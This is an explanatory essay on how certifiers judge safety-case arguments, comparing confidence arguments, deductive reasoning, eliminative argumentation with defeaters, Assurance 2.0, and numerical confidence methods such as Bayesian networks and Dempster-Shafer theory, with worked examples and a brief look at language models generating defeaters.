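Safety cases often mix the two kinds of material. Authors include material just in case, because almost anything can seem to add a little confidence, and the reader loses track of why the product is supposed to be safe. In 2011 Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed splitting the material into two arguments. The safety argument covers only hazards and how the design controls them. A separate *confidence argument* gives reasons to trust the safety argument, and its parts attach to the safety argument at *assurance claim points*. In a diagram, each point is a small black square on the link between two boxes.

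Rushby describes three kinds of place where a point can go, and the method P can illustrate each:

- **On an inference.** Why should representative encounters and enough trials make P fit?
- **On a piece of context**, such as a definition or a list that the argument relies on. Why is this the right record of the drone's operating conditions?
- **On a piece of evidence.** Why trust the simulator's logs of how close the aircraft came to each other?

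This makes the safety argument much shorter, so a reviewer can see whether it makes sense before examining the reliability of the logs. It also ties every doubt to a specific claim point, so the reviewer can see where nothing has been written. A statistician can review the points about trials while a safety engineer reviews the hazards.

The main drawback of keeping the confidence argument separate is that someone who reads only the safety argument will see claims without the reasons to doubt them. The authors must also keep the two arguments consistent whenever the design changes. And because the confidence argument also relies on inferences and evidence, a determined reviewer could ask for a third argument to support it.

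Rushby objects that the proposal makes arguments easier to read but doesn't explain how to assess what the confidence claims contribute. Combining the proposal with iTest shows this difficulty. A reviewer can ask the SPRY questions of a confidence argument, as of any other. But if that argument fails, the Integrate procedure leaves the safety argument unchanged, because failure spreads only from a conclusion to the arguments that use it as a premise. The reviewer would need an extra rule, or would have to turn the confidence claim into an ordinary premise, which undoes the separation between safety and confidence arguments.

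He would use claim points only for evidence. He thinks authors should justify each inference where they make it, which seems correct. On context, he argues that a definition only fixes what a term means, so it cannot be right or wrong. That holds for pure definitions, but a record of operating conditions can leave out icing, and the second applicant's definition of "fit" was clearly unsuitable. He could reply that anything that might be mistaken belongs in the main argument as a claim. This is a good rule, but somebody then has to check that the applicant hasn't hidden claims among the definitions.

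### Should the reasoning be deductive?

Rushby's objections come from a stricter view of what a reviewer should accept. True premises guarantee the conclusion of a *deductive* step but only support the conclusion of an *inductive* one. He accepts that an assurance argument as a whole can only be inductive, but wants to confine the uncertainty to one part of the argument.

The reviewer first rearranges the argument so that each step rests either on evidence or on other claims, but not both. The steps that rest on evidence may be inductive. For these, the reviewer weighs evidence such as test results and inspections, and treats the claim as settled once the weight passes some threshold. All the steps that rest on other claims must be deductive.

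Suppose an applicant argues that a component is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. The conclusion does not quite follow, because there might be a fourth mode. Rushby would require the applicant to add the premise that there are no other modes and to support it.

He argues against inductive reasoning steps, in which premises p₁ to pₙ suggest the conclusion c without guaranteeing it. Such a step must be missing some premise a that would make c follow, or it would be worthless. If the applicant knows what a is, they should add it. If they don't, nobody can estimate how likely a is to be false, so nobody can judge how much doubt the step leaves. He also thinks extra confidence claims don't help, because they either supply part of a, and so belong among the premises, or have no clear purpose.

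People tend to look for information that confirms what they already think, and the question "is this step strong enough?" makes that easy to do. It is easier to hold a reviewer to the question of whether the conclusion could be false while all the premises are true. The reviewer can also answer that question one step at a time, without considering whether another part of the case makes up for a gap in this one.

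One objection is that such arguments may be very hard to construct. Rushby answers that this may reflect how hard it really is to assure the system. A philosophical objection is that even scientific laws have endless exceptions, so no list of premises could exclude them all. For example, a metal bar expands in proportion to its temperature unless something rigid encases it or somebody is hammering one end flat. Rushby concedes that it is philosophical hubris to claim a complete list, but thinks the claim is useful because the applicant has to take a stand that reviewers can attack. If the premises needed for a deductive step have only weak evidence, he would change the system's design rather than weaken the logic.

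Holloway and Wasson take the opposite view, holding that arguments in aviation are almost all inductive and that a reviewer should look for enough confidence to act on rather than a guarantee. They also reject the boundary between evidence and the rest of the argument, on which Rushby's scheme depends. Holloway's slides *The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments Part 2* (2022) include the maxim "Evidence is not special." He and Wasson define evidence as just a premise that the argument's author is certain the audience already believes. On that definition, the argument has no separate layer in which to confine the doubt.

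The dilemma also has a gap, because we can sometimes estimate how often something goes wrong without knowing what it will be this time. Suppose a company has used the same kind of hazard analysis on forty products and later discovered a missed hazard in three of them. It has a rough idea of how far to trust the step from "we have dealt with every hazard we found" to "we have dealt with every hazard", even though it cannot name the one it may have missed. Engineers usually rely on past experience of this sort when they call a step good enough. Rushby's argument is much stronger for a new technology, which has no comparable record.

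Deductive form does not remove the difficulty in the P example either. The applicant can make the step deductive by adding the premise "any method with X and Y is fit for this purpose", but support for that premise would have to be inductive, drawn from experience with similar methods. Adding the premise does make the doubtful claim explicit, but a reviewer can get this benefit without requiring every step to be deductive. The reviewer can ask the applicant to write down what would have to be true for the conclusion to follow, then test that statement like any other premise. Rushby called his proposal radical and left open whether it would be feasible in practice.

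### The two questions about confidence

On both sides, the reviewer has to apply a threshold, and the SPRY method provides little help with it. On the required level of confidence, Holloway and Wasson describe the two legal standards, but their only aviation example is "enough to sign an approval certificate", which doesn't specify how much confidence that takes. Wasson and Holloway expect the level to depend on the DAL, but say that case studies will have to show how. Their exercises assume that the authority has already set the level.

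The reviewer needs what Holloway and Wasson call "argumentation judgment", by analogy with engineering judgment, to decide whether an argument reaches the required level. They consider advice on acquiring it beyond the scope of an introductory primer. They also reject probability as a theory of confidence, and another maxim in Holloway's slides is "Numbers are evil."

Their one concrete suggestion is to look for plausible defeaters. If a defeater is more believable than the required level of confidence, the argument fails. Read literally, this rule makes it harder for an objection to succeed as the standard gets stricter. In a criminal trial, the defence would have to prove its alternative account beyond a reasonable doubt to get an acquittal, while in a civil case it would only need to show that the account was more likely than not. Presumably they meant that when a decision requires more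 confidence, a less believable defeater should be enough to block it.

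## How does searching for reasons to doubt an argument show its strength?

Holloway and Wasson tell reviewers to look for plausible defeaters only at the last of their four questions, whereas in *eliminative argumentation* that search is the whole method. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) argue in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* that confidence in a claim should grow only as people find reasons to doubt it and show that those reasons are mistaken, so a test adds confidence only if it removes a doubt.

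The idea comes from a method of scientific reasoning called *eliminative induction*. In 1620 Francis Bacon criticised people who reach general conclusions by listing examples that agree with them. He thought a conclusion becomes stronger as it survives in more kinds of circumstance. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, retells an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who made Bacon's idea more precise. The biologist Karl von Frisch believed that bees can tell colours apart. He put sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether bees returned to it. But they might have been recognising the food by its smell or shape, so he varied those as well. A single trial with a different smell could reveal something about the role of smell, which repeating the original experiment a thousand times would not have done.

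The horn box's 500 pressure-chamber tests have the same limitation. If every box had been cold for only an hour, another 500 tests like these would not show how a box behaves after being cold all night.

### Three kinds of defeater

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein sort defeaters by the part of the argument they attack. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion might be false even if the evidence is sound.

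All three kinds can threaten the argument that the horn will work in service because it passed its 500 chamber tests.

| Kind | What it attacks | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The conclusion | After a night at −30 °C, the horn stays silent until 13,000 feet | Tests in which boxes left overnight at −30 °C sound on time |
| Undermining | The evidence | The tested boxes ran software version 3.0, but the applicant wants approval for 3.1 | Records showing that the boxes ran version 3.1 |
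| Undercutting | The reasoning | The chamber lowers the pressure more slowly than a damaged cabin would lose it | Measurements showing that the chamber can match the fastest loss expected in service |

If the rebutting defeater is true, the horn fails when pilots need it. If either of the other two is true, the horn may work, but the tests don't show this. Goodenough and colleagues don't think this difference matters for confidence, because each defeater is a reason for doubt. It does matter to the applicant, who may have to redesign the box in the first case but only repeat some tests in the second.

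When a defeater turns out to be true, Goodenough and colleagues say that developers can either repair the system or narrow the claim so that the failure no longer contradicts it. The horn's maker could claim only that the horn works if the aircraft has not spent the night below −20 °C. But this narrower claim wouldn't be enough to support Correctness, because cold nights are a foreseeable operating condition.

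BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical equipment, reports that it used eliminative induction for a certification in 2018 and that the technique appears to make an assurance case more honest. Auditors had already accepted cases that the company had built in other ways, so passing the audit would not show that the new method was better.

### Counting the doubts

Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence in a claim by counting how many of the defeaters identified so far have been resolved. They write the result as a *Baconian probability*, x|y, where x is the number resolved and y is the number identified. If x is zero, there is no information in favour of the claim, but that doesn't mean it has been disproved.

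Their main example is a program with four blocks of code. They want to show that it has no "egregious" errors, meaning errors that make the program fail every time it runs the block that contains them. One test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 successfully. The defeaters are:

- **Rebutting.** Each of the four blocks might contain an egregious error. The test rules this out for three of them, which gives 3|4.
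- **Undercutting.** Running every block successfully might not show that the blocks are free of egregious errors. But it does, by the definition of such an error, which gives 1|1.
- **Undermining.** The method for deciding whether the test succeeded might be unreliable, the results might belong to another version, or the record of which blocks ran might be wrong. Nobody has resolved these doubts, which gives 0|3.

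The total is 4|8. Goodenough and colleagues warn against simplifying this to 1|2 or reading it as 50%, because either would hide how many doubts remain.

The count also depends on how the analyst divides up the doubts. This program has only two routes through it, and an analyst could list one rebutting defeater for each route instead of each block. The same test would then score 1|2 on rebutting defeaters instead of 3|4. Goodenough and colleagues conclude that Baconian probabilities are not directly comparable between differently structured arguments. A certifier therefore cannot sensibly set a pass mark or use the scores to rank two applicants.

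It is also easy to improve a score without learning anything useful. Suppose the horn's maker has resolved three of five defeaters, and the remaining two are that the tests used the wrong software and that the horn fails after a cold night. The maker then raises the doubt that a random memory error may have corrupted the test report while somebody was typing it, which Graydon offers as an almost absurd example. A check against the original data resolves this doubt, so the measure goes from 3|5 to 4|6, or from 60% to about 67% as ordinary fractions. Resolving ten such doubts would take the measure to 13|15 without settling whether the horn fails after a cold night.

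In later work, which Graydon discusses, Goodenough and his colleagues advised focusing on the number of *unresolved* defeaters. In this example that number would stay at two, so adding trivial doubts would no longer help. But this count still treats all defeaters alike. It also makes careful reviewers look bad, because a month's search that leaves 2 of 60 doubts unresolved would score worse than an afternoon's search that leaves 1 of 5.

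Goodenough and colleagues defend counting by comparing it with ordinary probability. Suppose each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an egregious error. The chance that the program has no such errors is 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%, before the test and 99.9% after it. They think this increase is too small to convey how much the test achieved, while the move from 0|4 to 3|4 makes it clear.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. The test cut the chance of an error from about 0.4% to 0.1%, removing three-quarters of the doubt, which matches the count of 3|4. But the count and the probabilities agree only because every block was equally likely to contain an error. If the untested block 3 had a 1 in 100 chance instead, the test would cut the total chance from about 1.3% to 1.0%. That would remove less than a quarter of the doubt, but the count would still be 3|4.

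Counting resolved doubts can also leave out useful evidence. Suppose an applicant claims that a system fails less than once in 5,000 uses, and everyone agrees that 15,000 tests without a failure would resolve the main doubt. Under Goodenough and colleagues' scheme, another 15,000 successful tests would add nothing. But a certifier has good reason to prefer the longer series, because a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 5,000 would have about a 5% chance of passing 15,000 tests in a row and about a 0.25% chance of passing 30,000.

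Graydon traces the problem to a change in what the numbers mean. Cohen arranged his tests in order of importance, and each test included the variations from all the earlier ones, so a hypothesis that passed four tests had survived everything that one with three passes had, and more. A higher rank meant better support, but nobody could say how much better, or add the ranks. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein dropped the ordering and added the counts.

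They acknowledged that defeaters differ in importance but expected developers to leave out the unimportant ones. Graydon answers that two honest analysts can still divide the same doubts into different numbers of defeaters. He recommends giving the counts a different name from Cohen's ranks and telling readers that nobody has shown the counts to be a valid measure of confidence. His criticism seems right, but a list of unresolved defeaters is still a useful record of the remaining work, and the certifier can read it without counting the defeaters.

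### When can the search stop?

A score of 6|6 means that the applicant has resolved all six doubts, or defeaters, that anyone has thought of, but it doesn't rule out a seventh. Goodenough and colleagues accept this and settle for identifying as many defeaters as is "reasonable and practicable". They compare the search to hazard analysis, where engineers never know that they have listed every hazard.

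Their later scheme, as Graydon describes it, has two ways to end a line of questioning. The author marks a step "OK" if it is true by definition, because no doubt could then apply. Otherwise, the author can mark it "assumed OK" when raising another doubt seems unproductive. A reviewer can challenge that mark, but can't tell from it whether the author searched thoroughly or ran out of time.

The confidence arguments of Hawkins and colleagues also require the author to argue that the process for finding gaps in the safety argument was adequate. A certifier can then ask who searched for gaps, how they searched and whether they had any reason to ignore gaps.

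Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, propose a more demanding rule. Robin Bloomfield is a safety engineer at the consultancy Adelard and City, University of London, and *Assurance 2.0* is the method he and Rushby developed for building and assessing assurance cases. They want a case to be *indefeasible*, meaning that its authors have considered all credible objections thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision. They call this the "stopping condition" for both developing and assessing a case.

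Indefeasibility solves one problem with counting, because nobody needs to pursue a doubt that couldn't affect the decision, such as the one about the corrupted report. But an indefeasible case is easier to define than to recognise, because its authors have to be confident about objections they haven't thought of, and people who searched badly may be just as confident as people who searched well.

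A certifier could get some evidence about how many defeaters remain unfound by using a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose two teams search the same argument independently. Team A finds 20 serious defeaters and team B finds 15, of which 10 are also on team A's list. Team B found half of team A's defeaters, so it probably found about half of all the serious defeaters, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. This is probably an underestimate, because engineers with similar training tend to miss the same things, but even a rough estimate would be more informative than "assumed OK".

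### Does a resolved defeater add confidence?

Suppose a reviewer objects that the tested horn boxes ran the wrong software, but records then show that they ran the right version. It's not obvious that refuting the objection made the argument stronger.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, treat refuting a defeater as restoring the argument, and they then assess the claims it threatened "as if the defeater were absent". By contrast, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein hold that only refuting defeaters increases confidence. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

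The two sides disagree partly because they are assessing different things. Bloomfield and his colleagues are describing the logical status of a claim, meaning that the argument either supports the claim or doesn't. Goodenough and his colleagues want to describe how strongly someone should believe the claim.

How much refuting a doubt should raise a reviewer's confidence depends on whether the reviewer had already allowed for that doubt. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that the horn argument is sound, and 4 of the remaining 10 percentage points come from worry about the software version. When the records rule this out, confidence should rise to 0.90/0.96, or about 94%. If the reviewer had never thought about the version, their confidence should fall when someone raises the objection, and the records would then mostly restore it. Refuting the doubt about a corrupted report should make almost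 no difference in either case, because no sensible reviewer would have given it much weight.

The search as a whole can also increase confidence in the argument. If capable engineers with a strong incentive to find a fault spend a month on the argument and all their objections fail, a serious fault is less likely to remain. This is a reason to keep a record of refuted defeaters even if they no longer affect the argument's logic.

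But an objection can be "resolved" either by showing that it was wrong or by repairing the product or the argument. Suppose two applicants each report 40|40, but one showed that all forty objections were wrong, while the other found that all forty were correct and made a repair for each. Engineers who find many faults in a piece of software usually expect to find more, and the certifier should likewise worry that the second applicant's product or argument has more faults. So a useful record would separate the two kinds of resolution.

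### How Assurance 2.0 treats defeaters

In Assurance 2.0, the assessor checks whether the argument supports its conclusion (the positive perspective), and people also try to defeat the argument (the negative perspective). The assessor then examines the residual doubts, which are the defeaters that the applicant has knowingly accepted. Bloomfield and Rushby count these as four perspectives because they divide the positive one into a logical assessment and a probabilistic one.

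To support a claim, authors build arguments from five standard kinds of step. A *decomposition*, for example, splits a claim into parts. To show that a newly installed light works, an electrician might show that the bulb, the switch and the wiring work. The step also needs a *side-claim* that there is nothing else to consider. This makes the step deductive, as Rushby requires.

Assessors treat every step as sound until someone attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues considered having reviewers tick a box for each step they accept, but preferred defeaters because these record the reason for an objection. Someone might object to the light argument because the bulb could fail next week, even though all three parts work today. This defeater applies to the side-claim, because the electrician considered only the present.

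Each claim in the argument is then *true*, *false* or *unsupported*. The main rules are:

- A claim that rests on other claims is true only if all of those claims are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
- A defeater makes the claim it threatens unsupported if investigation has confirmed the defeater, or if nobody has finished investigating it.
- A refuted defeater has no effect.

If a reviewer of the horn box points out that nobody tested it after a cold night, the claim that the horn sounds on time becomes unsupported. The claim that the product possesses Correctness depends on that claim, and the top-level claim that the product possesses the Overarching Properties depends on Correctness, so both become unsupported too. This happens even if all the other evidence is excellent, because a deductive step guarantees its conclusion only when every premise is true.

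Even a confirmed defeater normally leaves a claim unsupported rather than false. "If the tests are valid, the horn works" doesn't imply that the horn fails if the tests are invalid. Similarly, proving that the tests used old software would not prove that the new software is faulty. The exception is what Bloomfield and colleagues call an *exact defeater*, which is the direct negation of a claim. Confirming an exact defeater makes the claim false, and refuting it makes the claim true.

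These rules allow the failure of a confidence argument to affect the safety argument, which was not possible in the iTest case, where the two were separate. A defeater can challenge any part of an argument, including evidence and the justification for a step, and the claims that depend on that part are then also in doubt.

The drawback is that a vague worry has the same immediate effect as proof of a fatal flaw. Bloomfield and colleagues let reviewers start with something as loose as "I think there is something wrong here", which is enough to leave the top-level claim unsupported. This is reasonable while people are still building and testing the case, because someone should look into the worry. When approval depends on the result, the certifier also needs a way to dismiss objections that nobody can make specific.

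Exact defeaters also allow authors to write eliminative arguments within Assurance 2.0. The electrician attaches the defeater "the light is faulty" and rules out a faulty bulb, switch and wiring, instead of arguing that the light works. Some people find this form more persuasive, and it may help authors who would otherwise look only for favourable evidence. But under the rules Bloomfield and colleagues state, refuting every listed cause only leaves "the light is faulty" unsupported. To show that it is false, the electrician would also have to establish that no other cause exists. The electrician needed much the same side-claim in the positive version, so reversing the argument doesn't remove the need to show that the list is complete.

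### Accepting the doubts that remain

No real product could win approval if its applicant had to refute every defeater. Assurance 2.0 therefore also lets the applicant mark a defeater as a residual doubt and explain why it is tolerable, instead of refuting it or repairing whatever is wrong. For instance, the horn's maker may have tested boxes after a week at −40 °C but not after a month. Another test might take too long, and the maker might have good reasons to think the sensor stops changing after the first day.

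For each such doubt, Bloomfield and Rushby require the applicant to consider how likely it is that accepting the doubt was a mistake, and the worst that could happen if it was. The combined risk must be below a threshold for concern. A small chance that the horn sounds a second late could pass this test more easily than the same chance that it never sounds.

The logical assessment treats a residual doubt as refuted once the applicant has justified it. The top-level claim can then be assessed as true, with the same status on the diagram as a claim with no remaining doubts. Certifiers who look only at that result will miss the most important judgments in the case, so they need to read the residual doubts and their justifications separately.

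Certifiers also need to consider the doubts together. Suppose an applicant accepts twenty independent doubts, each with a 1% chance of being a serious mistake. The chance that at least one is a serious mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Each doubt might look tolerable alone, but few certifiers would accept the combined risk for a system whose failure could be catastrophic.

### Recording and generating defeaters

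People in the field disagree about whether a certifier should see the refuted defeaters. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby quote their colleague Shankar's view that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". They also see a case for showing refuted defeaters, since certifiers often have doubts of their own and want to know whether the developers considered them. Their software can show or hide the refuted defeaters.

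Certifiers who do see the defeaters may need more than a one-line objection. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reports that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work", and proposes a standard form for recording each defeater. To design the form, the team collected 46 papers on assurance cases and on documentation practices in related fields, including AI evaluation. Two of the researchers coded the papers independently and then reconciled their results. The team used these results to derive 16 criteria, such as recording where a defeater came from, why it was dismissed and what risk remains after a repair.

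The resulting card has basic details such as a version number and status, followed by six headings:

- **What** part of the argument does the defeater threaten?
- **Why** does it matter, and what does the objection assume?
- **Who** raised or reviewed it, including any software they used?
- **When** does the problem arise?
- **Where** in the system or its surroundings does it apply?
- **How** will the team monitor or reduce it, and what risk will remain?

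Gohar and colleagues tried the card on two systems, a small drone and a set of DNA molecules that carry out logical operations. They also published twelve more cards covering seven systems. These examples show that the researchers can fill in the cards for quite different products. They have not yet run a user study to test whether other people would find more defeaters with the cards, or whether certifiers would make better decisions.

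The drone card describes a drone that combines radar, cameras and radio signals to detect other aircraft. The drone's safety argument relied on the assumption that several sensors would make detection more reliable. According to the card, however, disagreement between the sensors can make the drone switch back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The card would help a reviewer because it makes the mistaken assumption explicit.

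But the card also lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as violating a 2-second limit, and there is no explanation of how a delay between 1.5 and 2 seconds could violate it. The proposed fix is to keep the camera from pointing close to the sun, although the card also lists radar clutter and partly hidden objects as causes of the problem. A reviewer who checked only that every field was filled in would miss both difficulties.

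Gohar and colleagues describe a related danger they call *defeater hacking*, in which an applicant leaves out awkward defeaters, misclassifies them or chooses easy ones to make the argument look robust. Full cards for fifty minor doubts might be very persuasive to someone who doesn't ask what is missing. Gohar and colleagues suggest completeness criteria, automatic searches of logs and past failures, and third-party assessment as possible remedies.

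Language models could greatly reduce the effort this search takes. In 2024, researchers began testing whether models such as GPT-4 Turbo could generate defeaters. Gohar and some of the same colleagues published a method called CoDefeater that year, and they describe such work as keeping a human in the loop. Models have improved a great deal since then, so success rates from 2024 would be a poor guide to what current ones can do.

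A useful test would measure how many serious defeaters a model finds and how many of its suggestions waste the reviewer's time. It would be better to plant known flaws in otherwise sound arguments and count how many the model finds than to compare its output with an expert's list. That comparison would count a valid objection as an error whenever the expert had missed it. The arguments should be new, since published assurance cases and their criticisms may be in the model's training data.

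Defeaters that are easy to generate would also cause problems for the rules for handling them. A model could add 500 doubts to a case overnight, and under Assurance 2.0, each claim they challenged would be unsupported until someone had dealt with those doubts. If the applicant then refuted all 500 and they turned out to be trivial, a Baconian score of 3|5 would become 503|505, with the same two serious doubts still unresolved.

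## Can confidence in an argument be calculated?

A Baconian score counts doubts without measuring how serious each one is. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to improve on this by assigning probabilities, or similar numbers, to the evidence at the bottom of an argument and using them to calculate confidence in the top-level claim. If the calculation were trustworthy, a certifier could use it to compare two applicants' arguments or see which premise most needs better evidence.

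### Weighing one piece of evidence

Suppose a certifier starts out 50% confident that the horn box will work after a cold night. The box then passes the maker's cold test, which a working box would pass 90% of the time. How far this should raise the certifier's confidence depends on how often a *faulty* box would pass the same test.

If the test lasts all night, a faulty box might pass 30% of the time. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

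(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If the test lasts only an hour and the sensor barely cools, a faulty box might pass 85% of the time. The same calculation then gives only about 0.51. Both reports would record a pass, and a working box is equally likely to pass either test, so a reviewer who checks only whether the result fits the claim would treat the two tests alike.

A *confirmation measure* expresses how well a piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give one named after the statistician I. J. Good:

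log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

P(E | C) is the chance of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true, and P(E | not C) is the chance of seeing it if C is false. The ratio of the first to the second is 3 for the overnight test and about 1.06 for the hour-long one. A ratio of 1, which has a logarithm of zero, means the evidence doesn't help decide whether C is true.

The measure leaves out the certifier's starting belief. A certifier who was already 90% confident in the box would be about 90.5% confident after the hour-long test. Almost none of that confidence came from the test, yet it is higher than the 75% reached after the overnight test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, therefore first check, perhaps informally, that the weight of the evidence passes some threshold. They use the updated probability as their confidence in the claim only if it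 does.

They also separate the claim about what was measured, such as "The boxes sounded on time in the chamber," from the useful claim the applicant wants to support with it, such as "The horn sounds on time in service." The first can be settled from the test records. The confirmation measure applies to the step from the first claim to the second, where most of the doubt usually lies.

### Bayesian networks

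The many pieces of evidence in an argument often depend on one another. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram with a node for each uncertain statement and an arrow wherever the truth of one statement affects another. The analyst supplies a probability for each statement with no incoming arrows and a table of probabilities for each of the others. Software then applies Bayes' theorem across the whole diagram.

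Bloomfield and Rushby's example network for software testing has four nodes: whether the specification is correct, whether the software is correct, whether the test oracle is correct, and whether the software passes its tests. The oracle determines what the correct output should be. Engineers derive both the software and the oracle from the specification, so a mistake in the specification can produce a wrong program and an oracle that accepts it. A reviewer who combined separate confidence figures for the software and the oracle would miss this shared cause.

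In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the specification is 99% likely to be correct. The oracle is 95% likely to be correct if the specification is, but only 2% likely if it isn't. Faulty software passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with a bad one. They report that faulty software passes 33% of the time overall, but a weighted average of 5% and 30% can't exceed 30%, and the inputs they print give about 14%. They say they invented the numbers and care more about the relationships, which the mistake doesn't affect. But a certifier who saw only the output of the software that did the calculation would have had no reason to question the 33%.

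The network is more useful for "what if" questions. When Bloomfield and Rushby add an early check that the specification is easy to test against, their figure for accepting faulty software falls from 33% to 13%, which suggests that the oracle was a weak point.

Networks take a lot of work to build. A statement that depends on ten others, each either true or false, needs a table with 1,024 rows. Software also can't derive the network from the assurance argument, because the argument doesn't record which premises share a cause. Someone who understands the system has to work that out.

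### Sufficiency and insufficiency scores

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence at all. *Dempster-Shafer theory* distinguishes these cases by letting people leave some of their belief unassigned. Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013) apply it in *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments* by asking a reviewer to score each piece of evidence twice, once for their belief that it is sufficient for its claim and once for their belief that it is insufficient. Whatever remains, up to a total of 1, is uncertainty.

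The second score is meant to counter confirmation bias. Ayoub and colleagues cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The people who wrote and reviewed its safety case believed the aircraft was already safe, and they missed the design flaws that destroyed it.

In their worked example, the claim is that all of a system's hazards have been dealt with. Two kinds of evidence support the claim that hazard 2 is rare enough: a fault-tree analysis, which traces how failures could combine to cause the hazard, and test results. The reviewer scores the analysis 0.7 sufficient, 0.1 insufficient and 0.2 uncertain, and the tests 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Each supports the whole claim, so Ayoub and colleagues combine them with Dempster's rule:

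1. Add up the ways in which at least one is sufficient and neither is insufficient: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66.
2. Add up the ways in which they conflict: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19.
3. Discard the conflict and rescale: 0.66 / (1 − 0.19) = 0.815.

The same procedure gives an insufficiency of 0.111. The reviewer then works up to the top-level claim, allowing for gaps along the way.

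| Step | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the two kinds of evidence for hazard 2 | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| The justification for the permitted rate covers only 80% of cases | 0.652 | 0.089 | 0.259 |
| Average with hazard 1, scored 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.726 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Nothing addresses hazard 3, so keep two-thirds of each score | 0.484 | 0.063 | 0.453 |
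| Nothing covers hazards that occur together (30% of the claim), and the list omits three of six hazards | 0.169 | 0.022 | 0.809 |

Ayoub and colleagues would probably reject this argument because the uncertainty is so high. The applicant can also see from the scores, but not from a single probability of 0.169, that there is little evidence that the system is unsafe and that most of the argument is missing.

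Dempster's rule assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If the reviewer combined two copies of the same test report, its sufficiency would rise from 0.5 to about 0.69. Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that evidence in safety arguments often isn't independent and leave the problem to future work.

Researchers are still developing methods of this kind. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) presents one that uses subjective logic, in which every element of an argument has scores for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Like most of these proposals, it illustrates the calculation with a simple example.

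### NASA's test of the proposals

An example can show how a calculation works without showing that the answer is trustworthy. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages.

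Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each published example, then changed it to describe a case where any sensible reviewer would know roughly what the answer should be. Where possible, they kept the original weights and formulas so that nobody could accuse them of misapplying the technique. They got implausible results from nine of the twelve papers. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was a poor basis for variations, so the lack of implausible results from these three is not evidence that their techniques work.

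One set of counterexamples uses the method of Ayoub and colleagues. Graydon and Holloway expanded the example to 21 hazards. Formal proofs show that the design has eliminated the first 20, and fault-tree analysis and tests cover the last. When all the evidence is good, the overall sufficiency is 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof did not show that the design had eliminated it. They scored that proof 0.05 sufficient and 0.90 insufficient. The overall sufficiency fell only to 0.765, because the method averages across hazards and the other 20 scores largely offset the low one.

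They also tried a version in which the proofs are all sound but service records show hazard 21 occurring far more often than permitted. The overall sufficiency was 0.777, with an uncertainty of 0.096. The argument is acceptable by the only test Ayoub and colleagues suggest, which compares uncertainty with sufficiency.

Next, Graydon and Holloway kept the faulty proof but described hazards 1 to 19 as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that sufficiency fell from 0.765 to 0.079 and uncertainty rose to 0.868, so an acceptable argument became unacceptable because the hazards were divided differently. The new figures are wrong because they come from dividing the total by 21, although there are now three hazards. Dividing by three gives a sufficiency of 0.555, an insufficiency of 0.370 and an uncertainty of 0.075.

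The corrected result still supports their criticism that the score depends on an arbitrary choice. But the verdict no longer changes from accept to reject, since uncertainty is still low. The masking problem looks worse, because an argument that fails on one hazard out of three would still pass.

Ayoub and colleagues say that if one premise is enough to defeat an argument, the reviewer should check it directly, without aggregation. That would catch the bad proof. But they don't expect single premises in safety cases to matter that much, which is hard to accept when the claim is that *all* hazards have been dealt with.

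The second counterexample concerns a Bayesian network that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2012. The network's conclusion is that a system is safe because the design has eliminated hazards A and B. One input is the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards is complete.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
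| 85% (the original example) | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

An analyst who is almost certain that hazards are missing from the list should not be 86% confident that the system is safe. The network was a standard pattern intended for reuse in every step of an argument, so the same fault could recur at every level.

Other techniques failed in different ways. One questionnaire for judging a record of hazards asks whether there is information on the competence of the staff. Graydon and Holloway imagined a case in which the answer would be a confident yes because two engineers had a long, well-documented history of incompetence. A method by Cyra and Górski has the opposite fault to averaging. It multiplies belief across hazards, so a reviewer with high confidence or better about each of twenty hazards gets very low confidence in the system.

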